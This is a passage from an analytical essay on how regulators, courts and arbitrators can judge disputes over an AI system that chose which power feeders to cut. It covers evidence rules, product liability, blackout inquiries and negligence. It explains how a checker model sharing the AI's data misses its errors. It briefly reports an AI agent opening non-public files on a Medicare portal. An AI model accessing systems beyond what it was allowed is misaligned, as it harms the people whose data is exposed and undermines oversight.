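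Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system behind their evidence, how it was trained and the prompts they used. If the other side challenged the evidence as fabricated or altered, the party offering it would have to justify its admission. In Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal expected a final text soon. The Toronto Lawyers' Association thought existing rules could already cover AI.

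Rule 707 would apply to a passed check if the utility offered it to show that the AI chose correctly, because the check would then serve as an expert's opinion. The rule would not apply to a log that shows when the breakers opened, because that is evidence of an event.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has taken a different approach that makes it risky for a company to withhold evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Under it, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software, including AI and cloud services, counts as a product. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective.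 Products on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, so Eversheds Sutherland expects the two regimes to run side by side for a time (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

The rules on evidence work in stages:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
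3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant does comply but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the injured person shows they are likely.

The court also presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctions. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a similar rule had covered the Horizon cases, the Post Office would have had to hand over the fault reports or have the court presume that Horizon was defective.

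The clinic would gain little from the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a clinic run as a company can't, although an injured patient could. The patient would normally sue the AI's maker, not the utility that used it. The maker might well answer that its software worked perfectly and that the utility had supplied a bad register. She could reply that safe software would have warned the operator that the register was years old, but she might lose.

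National laws could change her chances. Germany published its act on 27 October, and its parliament added a power for courts to order disclosure from third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German patient suing the maker could therefore ask the court to order the utility to produce the register. The utility could sometimes refuse, for instance to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption that the AI was defective.

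Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, five days before the deadline, though the government said it would be on time. Italy has gone further with a separate decree, in force since 30 September. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly. "Anyone" might include a clinic run as a company.

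The European Commission proposed liability rules specifically for AI but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring them back. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

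### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose the utility gives the tribunal its decision record, which includes a pass from a second model. The tribunal has to decide how much that pass counts against the clinic.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 30% of disputed decisions are wrong. This is far above the AI's error rate of 1 in 1,000, because people mostly dispute decisions that they have some reason to think mistaken. A checker then examines each disputed decision, and it wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 disputed decisions, 300 are wrong and 700 are right:

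Right decisions that pass: 700 × 95% = 665

A checker that fails independently of the AI misses 5% of errors, as in the earlier example:

Wrong decisions that pass: 300 × 5% = 15

Chance that a passed decision is wrong: 15 ÷ (15 + 665) ≈ 2%

A checker that reads the same register as the AI misses 52.5%:

Wrong decisions that pass: 300 × 52.5% = 157.5

Chance that a passed decision is wrong: 157.5 ÷ (157.5 + 665) ≈ 19%

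The printout looks the same in both cases, but the remaining chance of error is almost nine times as high in the second. In general, where w is the share of disputed decisions that are wrong, m is the share of errors that the checker misses and f is the share of right decisions that it wrongly flags:

chance of error after a pass = (w × m) ÷ [(w × m) + (1 − w) × (1 − f)]

The answer also depends heavily on w, which the tribunal will rarely know with any precision.

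| Disputed decisions that are wrong | After a pass, if the checker misses 5% | After a pass, if it misses 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30% | 2% | 19% |
| 60% | 7% | 45% |

These averages cover all kinds of error, but the clinic alleges a particular kind, an omission from the register. A checker that reads the same register misses every one of those. If 30% of disputes about omissions are justified, then out of 1,000 such disputes all 300 wrong decisions pass, along with 665 right ones:

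300 ÷ (300 + 665) ≈ 31%

The checker flags a few right decisions and no wrong decisions of this kind, so the pass makes the clinic's case very slightly stronger. The effect is so small that the pass is practically useless as evidence on the clinic's point.

The calculation also depends on when the check ran, because it assumes that the checker examines decisions after people have disputed them. If the check instead ran on the evening itself and the utility dropped every plan it flagged, then every decision that reached a customer, and so every disputed one, had already passed. The check may have prevented many bad decisions, but it missed this one if the clinic is right. If 30% of disputed decisions are wrong, the chance of error is still 30% after the tribunal learns of the pass, however good the checker is.

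A tribunal should also be careful about comparing these percentages with the standard of proof. Both 2% and 19% are well below 50%, so a tribunal that relied on them alone would reject every complaint about a passed decision, including the 19% that were justified. Courts are generally reluctant to decide a case on an average alone, and here they wouldn't need to, because a copy of the register from that evening would show whether the clinic was on it. That copy would outweigh any checker's pass.

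### Questions for the side that relies on a check

The committee's draft note to Rule 707 lists what a judge would usually consider, including the inputs, validation in similar circumstances, record-keeping, independent evaluation and the opponent's access. A regulator or court doesn't need a new rule to ask about these things. Anyone who offers a passed check as evidence should be able to answer the following questions:

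1. Which data, models and suppliers did the checker share with the system it checked? If both read the same register, the pass is no evidence that the register was complete. The utility should also say how often both were wrong together, and how it measured this.
2. How often does the checker miss errors, and how often does it flag right decisions, in conditions like those of the disputed event? Results from quiet evenings may not hold in an ice storm. The answer should include the number of cases, who chose them and how the testers knew the correct result.
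3. What faults do the utility and its suppliers know of or suspect? This should cover fault reports, earlier complaints and internal warnings, including faults that staff considered irrelevant. A named person should sign the answer, so that someone is answerable if it leaves out the equivalent of the 2010 notes.
4. Which versions of the AI, the checker, the rules and the data were in use, and what changed before and after? A validation study of an older version may no longer apply. A correction made the week after the outage may point to the cause.
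5. Can the other side's expert examine the decision record and run the system with different inputs? If the vendor objects that this would reveal trade secrets, the tribunal can restrict who sees the results or appoint a neutral expert. If the vendor refuses that too, the tribunal should give the pass no weight.

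## Choosing the body that decides

The clinic needs a body that can make the utility answer its questions. Several bodies could take up the complaint, and each would judge something different. A grid authority would check whether the utility shed 100 MW in time, a regulator would assess whether its method of choosing feeders was reasonable, and a court would decide whether it owes anyone money. The utility could therefore win before one body and lose before another without either ruling being wrong.

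### Six bodies compared

The table describes the usual position in the United States. The speeds are rough.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to evidence | What it can order | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's own review | Days to weeks | Knows its own network best | None | Complete | Corrections, new rules, voluntary payments | The regulator or a court |
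| Reliability authority (NERC and its regional bodies) | Months to years | Strong on running a grid | Separate from the utility, though the industry helps write the standards | Logs and recordings from the companies it oversees | Penalties and repairs for breaches of its standards | FERC, then a federal appeals court |
| Sector regulator, such as a state utility commission | Months, sometimes years | Strong on prices and service, often weaker on software | Separate from the utility but exposed to politics | Can demand documents and testimony | Changes in practice and, in some states, refunds or compensation | A court, usually after the regulator has reheard the case |
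| Independent accident investigator | About a year for a large event | Specialist teams | High, unless its members come from the companies involved | Legal powers or voluntary cooperation | Nothing; it recommends | Nobody needs to, since nothing it writes is binding |
| Arbitrator | Weeks to months | The parties can pick a specialist | Depends on who chooses and pays | Mostly what the parties hand over | Whatever the parties' agreement allows, usually money | A court, on narrow grounds |
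| Court | Often years | General; relies on expert witnesses | Usually the highest | Can compel disclosure | Damages and injunctions | A higher court |

The quickest body is also the least independent, which is the main reason for having more than one.

A state commission's hearings resemble a trial. Arizona Capitol Times' *What is a rate case?* (2026) describes how the Arizona Corporation Commission, a regulator with five elected members, decides whether a utility may raise its prices. Once staff have checked the application, other parties can apply to join, including the state's consumer advocate, environmental groups and large customers such as Walmart. After the hearing, a judge recommends an order, which the commissioners can change before they vote.

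A party that loses can ask the commission to rehear the case and can then go to court. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, filed three such requests in March 2026, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Attorney General Mayes sparks turf war with Arizona Corporation Commission* (2026). The commission's lawyer answered that policy disagreements aren't legal errors, and that neither a rehearing nor a court should settle them. Judges often take a similar view of regulators' choices. A court would probably overturn a commission that had ignored its own procedure, but it would be much more reluctant to decide for itself that dialysis ranks above gas supply. The commission may therefore have the final say over the ranking in practice, even though a court can review its decisions.

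Commissions also hear complaints against individual utilities. RTO Insider reports that Nexamp, a solar developer, filed one in New York accusing National Grid of unfairly raising the cost of connecting to the utility's network. The clinic's complaint would be smaller but could follow much the same process.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

Accident investigators can't issue orders, and this is partly deliberate. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules on air accidents, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages.

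One reason is that an operator who thinks her answers could get her fired will say as little as she can, and she may be the only person who knows what was on her screen. Another is that something can cause an outage without being anyone's fault. The invented utility's yearly update of its register helped to cause the clinic's outage, but it may not have broken any rule. A body looking for a culprit might stop once it had found one, perhaps the operator who approved the plan, and leave the register as it was.

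The separation has drawbacks. People who were hurt want someone to decide who was responsible, but that isn't the investigator's job, so a second body has to repeat much of the investigation. It helps if both bodies can use the factual record, such as logs and measurements, while the investigator keeps its interviews confidential. But staff may still hold back because they know that lawyers will read the published report.

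### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power, some of them for several days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The software that failed that afternoon was ordinary software, not AI, but the operators were in much the same position as anyone who relies on a machine to alert them when something is wrong.

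FirstEnergy's control room had software that sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a reading went out of bounds. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the software stalled, and nothing alerted the operators. They heard no alarms and assumed that nothing had triggered one. At 2:41 the server running the software failed. The system moved everything to a backup, as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the servers and believed they had solved the problem. They didn't check with the operators, who still didn't know they had lost their alarms.

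Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each line tripped while carrying less than its rated limit. People outside the company called to report trouble, but the operators' own screens did not show it, and they tended to discount the calls. They began to realise that the computers were at fault only at about 3:42.

The Midwest Independent System Operator, the regional organisation that should have backed them up, used a program that estimated the condition of the whole network every few minutes. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix an error and then forgotten to switch them on again. Shortly after 4:05 a fourth major line tripped, and within minutes the failure had spread across the region.

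A joint task force of the American and Canadian governments investigated. Its members collected logs and control room recordings and interviewed staff. Working out the order of events took weeks, partly because many of the recorders' clocks were out of sync. Engineers then simulated the afternoon to test what the grid could have survived at each point. They concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped might have prevented the cascade. The operators had the authority to do that but didn't know it was needed.

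Finding the software fault took longer. General Electric, which had supplied the alarm program, needed weeks of testing to reproduce the failure. The fault was a race condition, in which two parts of a program change the same data at the same time and corrupt it.

The task force published its final report in April 2004, just under eight months after the blackout. It put the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council hadn't understood how weak the local network was, FirstEnergy hadn't noticed conditions getting worse, it hadn't trimmed its trees, and the organisations overseeing the wider grid hadn't supported it effectively. FirstEnergy objected that events on its own system couldn't explain such a large blackout.

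The investigators also found breaches of NERC's standards, but those standards were voluntary and NERC couldn't penalise anyone. The first of the report's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, FERC put NERC in charge of writing and enforcing the standards, and the first 83 became binding in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. The task force couldn't fine FirstEnergy and needed Congress to act on its recommendation, but it probably did more to change the industry than a fine would have.

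### The blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power, in places for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up an expert panel two weeks later under EU rules. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 panel members from grid companies, national regulators and the EU's agency for energy regulators, under two chairs from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout hadn't affected. The panel published its factual findings in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026.

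The trouble was too much voltage, which had never caused a blackout in Europe before. Power stations disconnect to protect themselves when voltage rises too far. Many of them had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and set off the next. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, three groups of generators tripped within 20 seconds:

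355 MW + 727 MW + 928 MW = 2,010 MW

Automatic load shedding then started in both countries, but it couldn't stop the collapse because it protects against a shortage of generation, not against high voltage.

This wasn't an AI failure either. If anything, people were too slow. Spain controlled part of its voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that lower it, and staff connected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes. Under the time test described earlier, this was a job for a machine, though a simple controller might have been enough.

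The inquiries differed most over responsibility. Carbon Brief reports that an official Spanish inquiry in June 2025 blamed errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The operator's own account, published the same month, pointed to the voltage control that power plants are required to provide (Red Eléctrica, 2025). *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report* describes a continuing dispute between the operator and private energy companies.

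Red Eléctrica (2026) overstated the European panel's findings when it announced that the panel's report had shown no breach or conduct by the company that could have caused the blackout. The panel stated that it didn't intend to allocate liability, and left that to national authorities. It found that some generators had departed from the rules on voltage control, which supports part of the company's case. But it also listed the hand-switched reactors as a contributing factor, and a factor can contribute to a blackout even if no one broke a rule.

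| Inquiry | Who ran it | Published | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish official probe | The government | June 2025 | Errors at conventional plants and bad planning by the grid operator |
| Red Eléctrica's report | The grid operator | June 2025 | Inadequate voltage control by generators |
| ENTSO-E's panel | 49 European experts | October 2025 and March 2026 | Many interacting causes; no view on liability |

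The panel had its own problem with independence. Its members included one expert from Red Eléctrica, one from the Portuguese grid company and three from Spain's regulator. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, which left little room before generators disconnected. That limit contributed to the blackout, as did the rules on how generators should support the voltage. The regulator's staff were therefore helping to examine arrangements that their own organisation supervised. Without them, the panel would have lost people who understood the Spanish system, so appointing chairs from unaffected countries was a sensible compromise.

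The panel also struggled to get data, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Digital Substation reports that the panel couldn't fully reconstruct the swings in the minutes before the blackout because the network had too few precise, time-stamped sensors. The 2003 task force had complained of something similar.

### What regulators knew about utilities' AI in 2026

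Both investigations could assume that everyone knew which systems were running, but a regulator that receives the clinic's complaint may not know that an AI chose the feeder. According to a law-firm note published by Mondaq (2026), no American state commission had issued formal guidance on how utilities use AI in their operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination.

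Since then two more states have taken it up:

- **Arizona.** The commission has asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, purchasing and planning. The docket is still open, and the commission was due to hold a workshop in October.
- **New York.** On 17 September the Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* says officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. The first reports were due within 60 days, or about 16 November, but no account of what they contained seems to have appeared by early December.
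- **Connecticut.** On 13 October the attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to open a review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* lists what they want utilities to disclose, including each system's purpose, how far people oversee it, and its use in storm response and grid operations.

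*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls New York's order an audit, but as described it is closer to an inventory. The commission wants to learn what AI the utilities have before it decides what rules they need, which is reasonable. But it also means that in late 2026 some of the country's most active regulators were still finding out where utilities used AI and weren't yet judging its decisions.

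An inventory won't help much if the utilities can't explain individual decisions. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with what practitioners have said about other fields.

A regulator also has to hear about an incident in time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The portal is a public service, not a control system, so the case isn't evidence about AI in control rooms, but such a delay would matter just as much there. If a utility recorded over its control room audio every 60 days, a regulator who heard about an outage after ten weeks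 could no longer obtain the recording.

NERC already requires companies to report load shedding of 100 MW or more, normally within about a day. The hypothetical utility would have to report its outage because of its size, but the requirement doesn't specifically cover whether software picked the feeders. Adding that question would take very little work.

### Could an AI be the arbitrator?

If human institutions are slow to learn about AI, letting an AI settle the disputes may seem appealing. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitrators, began offering this in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Its AI, developed using past construction awards, reads the documents, summarises and assesses each side's claims, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Both sides must agree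 to use the system.

The association expects it to save time and money. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of its awards with those of human arbitrators, so it isn't known whether its awards are as accurate or how often the human changes a draft.

Some of the disputes that follow a power cut would suit such a system well. In the invented case, 40 feeders serve 40,000 customers. Suppose 2% of them claim for spoiled food:

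40,000 × 2% = 800 claims

800 × 45 minutes = 600 hours for people working unaided

800 × 6 minutes = 80 hours for people reviewing an AI's drafts

The claims are small, similar and easy to document, and most customers would prefer an answer this month to a better one next year. But if the AI gets 5% of them wrong and the reviewers, who spend six minutes on each claim, catch half of those errors, 20 customers will still receive a wrong decision, so the arrangement is fair only if they can appeal.

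Consent is harder to establish here than in construction. Two building firms can choose an AI arbitrator knowing what they are giving up, but a household that accepted an arbitration clause buried in its electricity contract has made little real choice. The utility should therefore ask for the household's agreement after the dispute has arisen and offer a human arbitrator as the alternative. People on other feeders, who would lose power more often if the clinic won protection, aren't parties to the arbitration.

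Arbitration awards are generally hard to appeal. American courts will set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator who exceeded her powers, but usually not because she got the facts or the law wrong. A mistake in the AI's draft would therefore tend to become permanent once a human had signed it. Parties could agree in advance on a second arbitrator who hears appeals without seeing the first draft. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent, and recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. His paper is about organising groups of AI agents, mainly in science, and he presents its principles as proposals for researchers to test. The evidence on shared errors described earlier gives some support to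 his recommendation on choosing reviewers.

The arbitrator's signature raises the same problem the operator had with her feeder plan. An arbitrator who signs every draft adds little beyond a name. The association could measure how much its reviewers add by slipping flawed drafts into their work, as airports test screeners with fake weapons, and publishing how many they catch. Somebody also has to answer for the award. Törnberg argues that accountability for AI agents has to rest with identifiable people or organisations, since an agent can be copied or replaced.

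Hanoi has limited AI to an earlier stage of the process. The city plans to use it to rate the risk of electrical fires from smart-meter and sensor data, beginning in three wards. VietNamNet's *Hà Nội sẽ thí điểm dùng AI cảnh báo nguy cơ cháy* (2026) reports that the system may warn the authorities, who then inspect, but may not fine anyone or cut off their power. In the clinic's case, an AI could similarly compare the register with public lists of clinics and point out the gap. It shouldn't decide the case, because the dispute is partly about whose needs come first, the harm may be grave, and the result affects people who never agreed to let a machine decide.

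### Slow, captured or short of expertise

People who would rather trust software can point to how badly human institutions sometimes work.

A Connecticut case shows how slow regulatory review can be. In December 2025 Eversource, an electricity company, asked the state's regulator to let it recover almost $1 billion in costs from storms between 2018 and 2023, plus $340 million in interest. In *Attorney General Tong Urges PURA to Reject Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2026), Connecticut's attorney general accuses the company of filing 74 requests for more time, totaling over 1,000 days. Eversource responds in Connecticut Public's *Connecticut attorney general blasts Eversource rate request as utility defends proposal* (2026) that it first filed in 2023 and that the regulator's former chair refused to start the review while the interest built up. It also says its staff have answered roughly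 1,700 questions. Whichever side is right, customers could end up paying the interest that built up during the delay.

Deadlines are the obvious remedy, and the attorney general's own brief points out that a different kind of filing would have imposed one on the regulator. A regulator could also make whichever side causes a delay bear its cost. Splitting the complaint would help the clinic most, because somebody can check and correct a register in ten working days while the argument over compensation continues for as long as necessary. ENTSO-E's panel did something similar, publishing the facts about five months after the blackout and its analysis of the causes later.

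Arizona's commission faces accusations of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. In KJZZ's *Reports on GOP PAC add to questions about Arizona Corporation Commission's utility* (2026), an environmental watchdog group says that one commissioner helped solicit $50,000 sponsorships from companies, including utilities, for events where sponsors could meet regulators. It also says that all five commissioners attended at least one event. The president of the organization behind the events told the Washington Post that they were appropriate because nobody took official action there. The allegations don't prove that a sponsor changed any decision, but they give a small clinic that can't afford a sponsorship reason to wonder whether its complaint would count as much as a sponsor's conversation with a regulator.

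The commission also enforces its own ethics code and orders its own recusals, as KJZZ's *Mayes calls on Republican utility regulator to step away from APS* (2026) explains. When Mayes asked its chairman, Nick Myers, to withdraw from two cases because he had attacked her publicly, he considered the request and found no reason to. Both officials were running for re-election, so some of the quarrel was probably campaigning, which is a reason to let a judge decide such requests. States could also make commissioners disclose their meetings with companies and wait some years before working for them.

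Consumer advocates and courts offer another check, but a slow one. Arizona Capitol Times' *How would APS and TEP's formula rate adjustments work?* (2026) describes the state consumer advocate's challenge to a commission policy that lets utilities adjust prices every year with less scrutiny. The appeals court held that the commission had broken the law on rule-making. The state supreme court then sent the case back to a lower court, and in February 2026 the commission still approved the first such price mechanism. For a ruling to matter, an advocate may need to ask the court to suspend the policy while it decides.

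The remaining doubt is whether regulators have the expertise. In *Marquez Peterson puts hot potato in ACC's lap*, a hostile opinion column, Rappaport asks how Arizona's commissioners are qualified to judge such technical matters. The question is fair, since they hear up to 40 or 50 rate cases a year, by one commissioner's count. Few states could afford a team of AI specialists for the handful of disputes they would see, but several could share one, much as ENTSO-E's panel drew on 16 countries. For a single case, a regulator can appoint a neutral expert at the utility's expense.

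Sharing knowledge with the industry is cheaper but can make regulatory capture worse. In November 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, launched a forum on AI and the grid for regulators, laboratories and universities. In *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders*, Riley quotes the forum's co-chair, a senior NERC official, on the new problems AI brings with data quality, cybersecurity and staff skills. A regulator would probably learn a lot there, but membership is by invitation only, so the clinic wouldn't hear what other members had taught the regulator.

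None of these remedies makes an institution as fast as software, but they don't need to, because most disputes after an outage can wait for weeks. The urgent decisions are the operator's to make.

### The clinic's complaint, body by body

The clinic's complaint might travel as follows. The times are invented.

1. **The utility, in the first two weeks.** The clinic asks for its register entry as it stood that evening and demands that the utility keep all its records. An employee confirms that the clinic was missing and adds it. This is the most valuable thing the clinic will get from anyone, since it protects the patients in the next shortage. The utility offers to pay for spoiled medicines but doesn't admit that its rules were at fault.

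2. **The reliability authority, over the following months.** NERC's regional body checks whether the utility obeyed the instruction. It shed 100 MW within 10 minutes, so it passes. The clinic isn't a party and can't appeal. The finding is correct and does nothing for it.

3. **The state regulator, within a year.** The clinic complains that the utility had no sound way of keeping its register up to date. The commission can demand the decision record, hear the consumer advocate and order the utility to contact every medical site annually. It could find against the utility even though NERC's regional body cleared it. If a city owns the utility, the commission may have no power over it, and the clinic would have to go to the city council or the utility's board.

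4. **An investigator, probably never.** The United States has no permanent independent investigator for power cuts, and one clinic's outage wouldn't justify a task force. It might if patients had died, or if several utilities had bought the same AI and all of them had missed their dialysis clinics. The regulator could then appoint an outside team to look for causes and keep its own staff for the question of fault.

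5. **An arbitrator, if both sides agree.** This could settle the amount of compensation in a couple of months. The clinic should probably refuse if the process is confidential and it wants other clinics to learn what happened.

6. **A court, over several years.** The clinic can sue for its losses, although utilities' terms of service often limit what they owe for an interruption. Its patients may not get that far. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a tenant's claim against Consolidated Edison after he fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, because the electricity for the stairs was supplied under his landlord's contract. A patient who was hurt when her dialysis machine stopped could meet the same answer, since the utility's customer was the clinic.

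## Imposing consequences for wrong decisions

If the state regulator finds that the invented utility should have kept its register up to date, it still has to decide what consequences to impose. Compensating the clinic would leave the register uncorrected, and a fine wouldn't cover the clinic's losses.

A sanction can repair harm, deter carelessness, force a correction or show that someone is accountable for the decision. Most sanctions do one of these well and the others badly.

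| Tool | Best suited to | In the invented case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Repairing harm | The utility pays for spoiled medicines and for moving patients | Money can't undo a permanent injury |
| Fine | Deterring carelessness | The utility pays a penalty for neglecting its register | The clinic gets nothing, and customers may end up paying |
| Licence condition | Forcing a correction | The utility must contact every medical site once a year | Someone has to check that it does |
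| Order withdrawing the AI's authority | Preventing a repeat until someone corrects the fault | A rotation list replaces the AI's selection | The replacement may have the same fault |
| Personal sanction | Showing that someone answers | The utility dismisses a manager who hid warnings about the register | It may fall on the wrong person |

### Penalties for breaking reliability standards

In the United States, a company that breaks one of NERC's reliability standards faces a maximum penalty of $1,584,648 per violation, per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, which was current to 13 August 2026. FERC's January 2025 rule in the Federal Register raised the maximum from $1,544,521. The maximum that applies is the one in force on the day the penalty is assessed, even if the violation happened years earlier. Agencies normally adjust such figures for inflation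 every year. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown left no official inflation figure for October 2025, according to a shipping regulator's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Actual penalties can be much smaller than this maximum. Six utilities owned by Exelon agreed to pay a total of $1.8 million, according to RTO Insider's *FAC* (2025), an average of $300,000 each. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* (2026) lists a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy, whose staff allegedly ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to a loss of power for several customers. It also lists a settlement in which the Texas company Luminant paid nothing.

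The company's conduct before and after a violation affects the amount. According to Mondaq's law-firm note, NERC's Sanction Guidelines take account of:

- whether management was involved in an intentional violation or an attempt to conceal one
- the company's full compliance history
- whether it reported the violation itself
- whether it cooperated with the investigation
- whether it had a compliance programme in place

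Reporting a violation, cooperating and having a genuine compliance programme count in the company's favour, and concealment counts heavily against it. NERC also has simplified procedures that let companies correct low-risk violations without a full penalty case.

FERC applies its Penalty Guidelines in its own investigations but not when it reviews NERC's penalties. In a policy statement, FERC cut the starting score for a reliability violation from sixteen to six and increased the additions for risk of harm. Penalties therefore rise more steeply with risk than they would have under the original proposal. FERC's staff can also close a self-reported case without sanctions.

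### Does it matter that an AI did it?

Mondaq's note raises but doesn't answer the question of whether an AI-driven violation brings the same exposure as a human one. *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, which Schlottmann wrote for a company that sells compliance services, says AI doesn't change a company's basic obligations. The wording of the standards supports this view, because it places the duty to keep the grid reliable on the organisation. A utility that sheds 60 MW when ordered to shed 100 MW has therefore failed whether a person or a program chose the feeders.

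The size of the penalty could still differ. A company can break a reliability standard unintentionally, but intent makes the violation worse. Software has no intent for NERC to assess, so investigators would have to look at the people around it. A manager who knew that the AI kept shedding too little load and left it running would probably be in a worse position than an operator who misread a screen once. An automated fault can also repeat every day until somebody notices, which could raise the total penalty because the maximum is set per day.

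The difference matters more where intent is part of the offence. FERC's rule against market manipulation covers fraud, which requires intent or recklessness. If two generators' bidding programs began coordinating without anyone planning it, the companies might be accused of manipulation, but FERC would have to show what their staff knew or chose to ignore.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors including the gravity of the breach, whether it was negligent or intentional, and whether the company reported it.

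Both providers and deployers can be fined. This year's amendments extended fines to breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), which broadly require earlier providers and suppliers to share the information that a system's current provider needs. A vendor that refuses to explain its component could therefore face a fine as well as a contract dispute.

If the feeder AI counted as high-risk, the utility would probably be most exposed under Article 26(4), which requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The utility controlled the register, which left out dialysis clinics and was therefore a poor basis for deciding who could safely lose power. But the duties for infrastructure don't apply yet, and each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a city-owned utility might escape a penalty.

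### Negligence

A clinic or patient who wants money will usually have to sue. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the utility owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

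B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's online Digest, Htin argues that this formula breaks down when the precaution is human oversight. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, a doctor can't check its findings at any cost, so B is effectively infinite. A court might then excuse everyone. Or it might infer from the accident that someone must have been careless, which doesn't help companies decide what to do beforehand.

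Htin would replace the vague duty to supervise with duties that a court can check:

1. The deployer must design the operator's job around what people can do, and train her on the system's failures. He cites Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its pilots failed for several minutes to notice a faulty autothrottle.
2. The developer must show that its system is robust. If an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework.
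3. Both must monitor the system after release. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and a developer that ignored a known fault would be negligent.

The first duty is a clear improvement on requiring someone to be present. Htin goes too far, though, in calling it a breach to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids to interpretation, because the experiments described earlier found that explanations don't reliably make people better at spotting an AI's errors. A developer might satisfy the second duty by documenting every step and still sell a system that fails often, because NIST's framework sets no limits on error rates. The central database might do the most good, since courts and companies can't estimate P without knowing how often these systems fail.

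In the invented case the formula gives a fairly definite answer. P should be the reduction in risk that a precaution achieves, not the whole risk. By the earlier figures, asking organisations to confirm their register entries costs $20,000 a year and prevents 0.16 wrong selections. Suppose the average harm from a wrong selection is $500,000:

0.16 × $500,000 = $80,000 a year

The benefit is four times the cost, so it would be negligent to skip the check. Now suppose that the utility could instead hire a second operator for $150,000 a year. She would read the same register, so she couldn't catch omissions from it. At best she would prevent the other half of the AI's errors, which come to 0.2 a year:

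0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 a year

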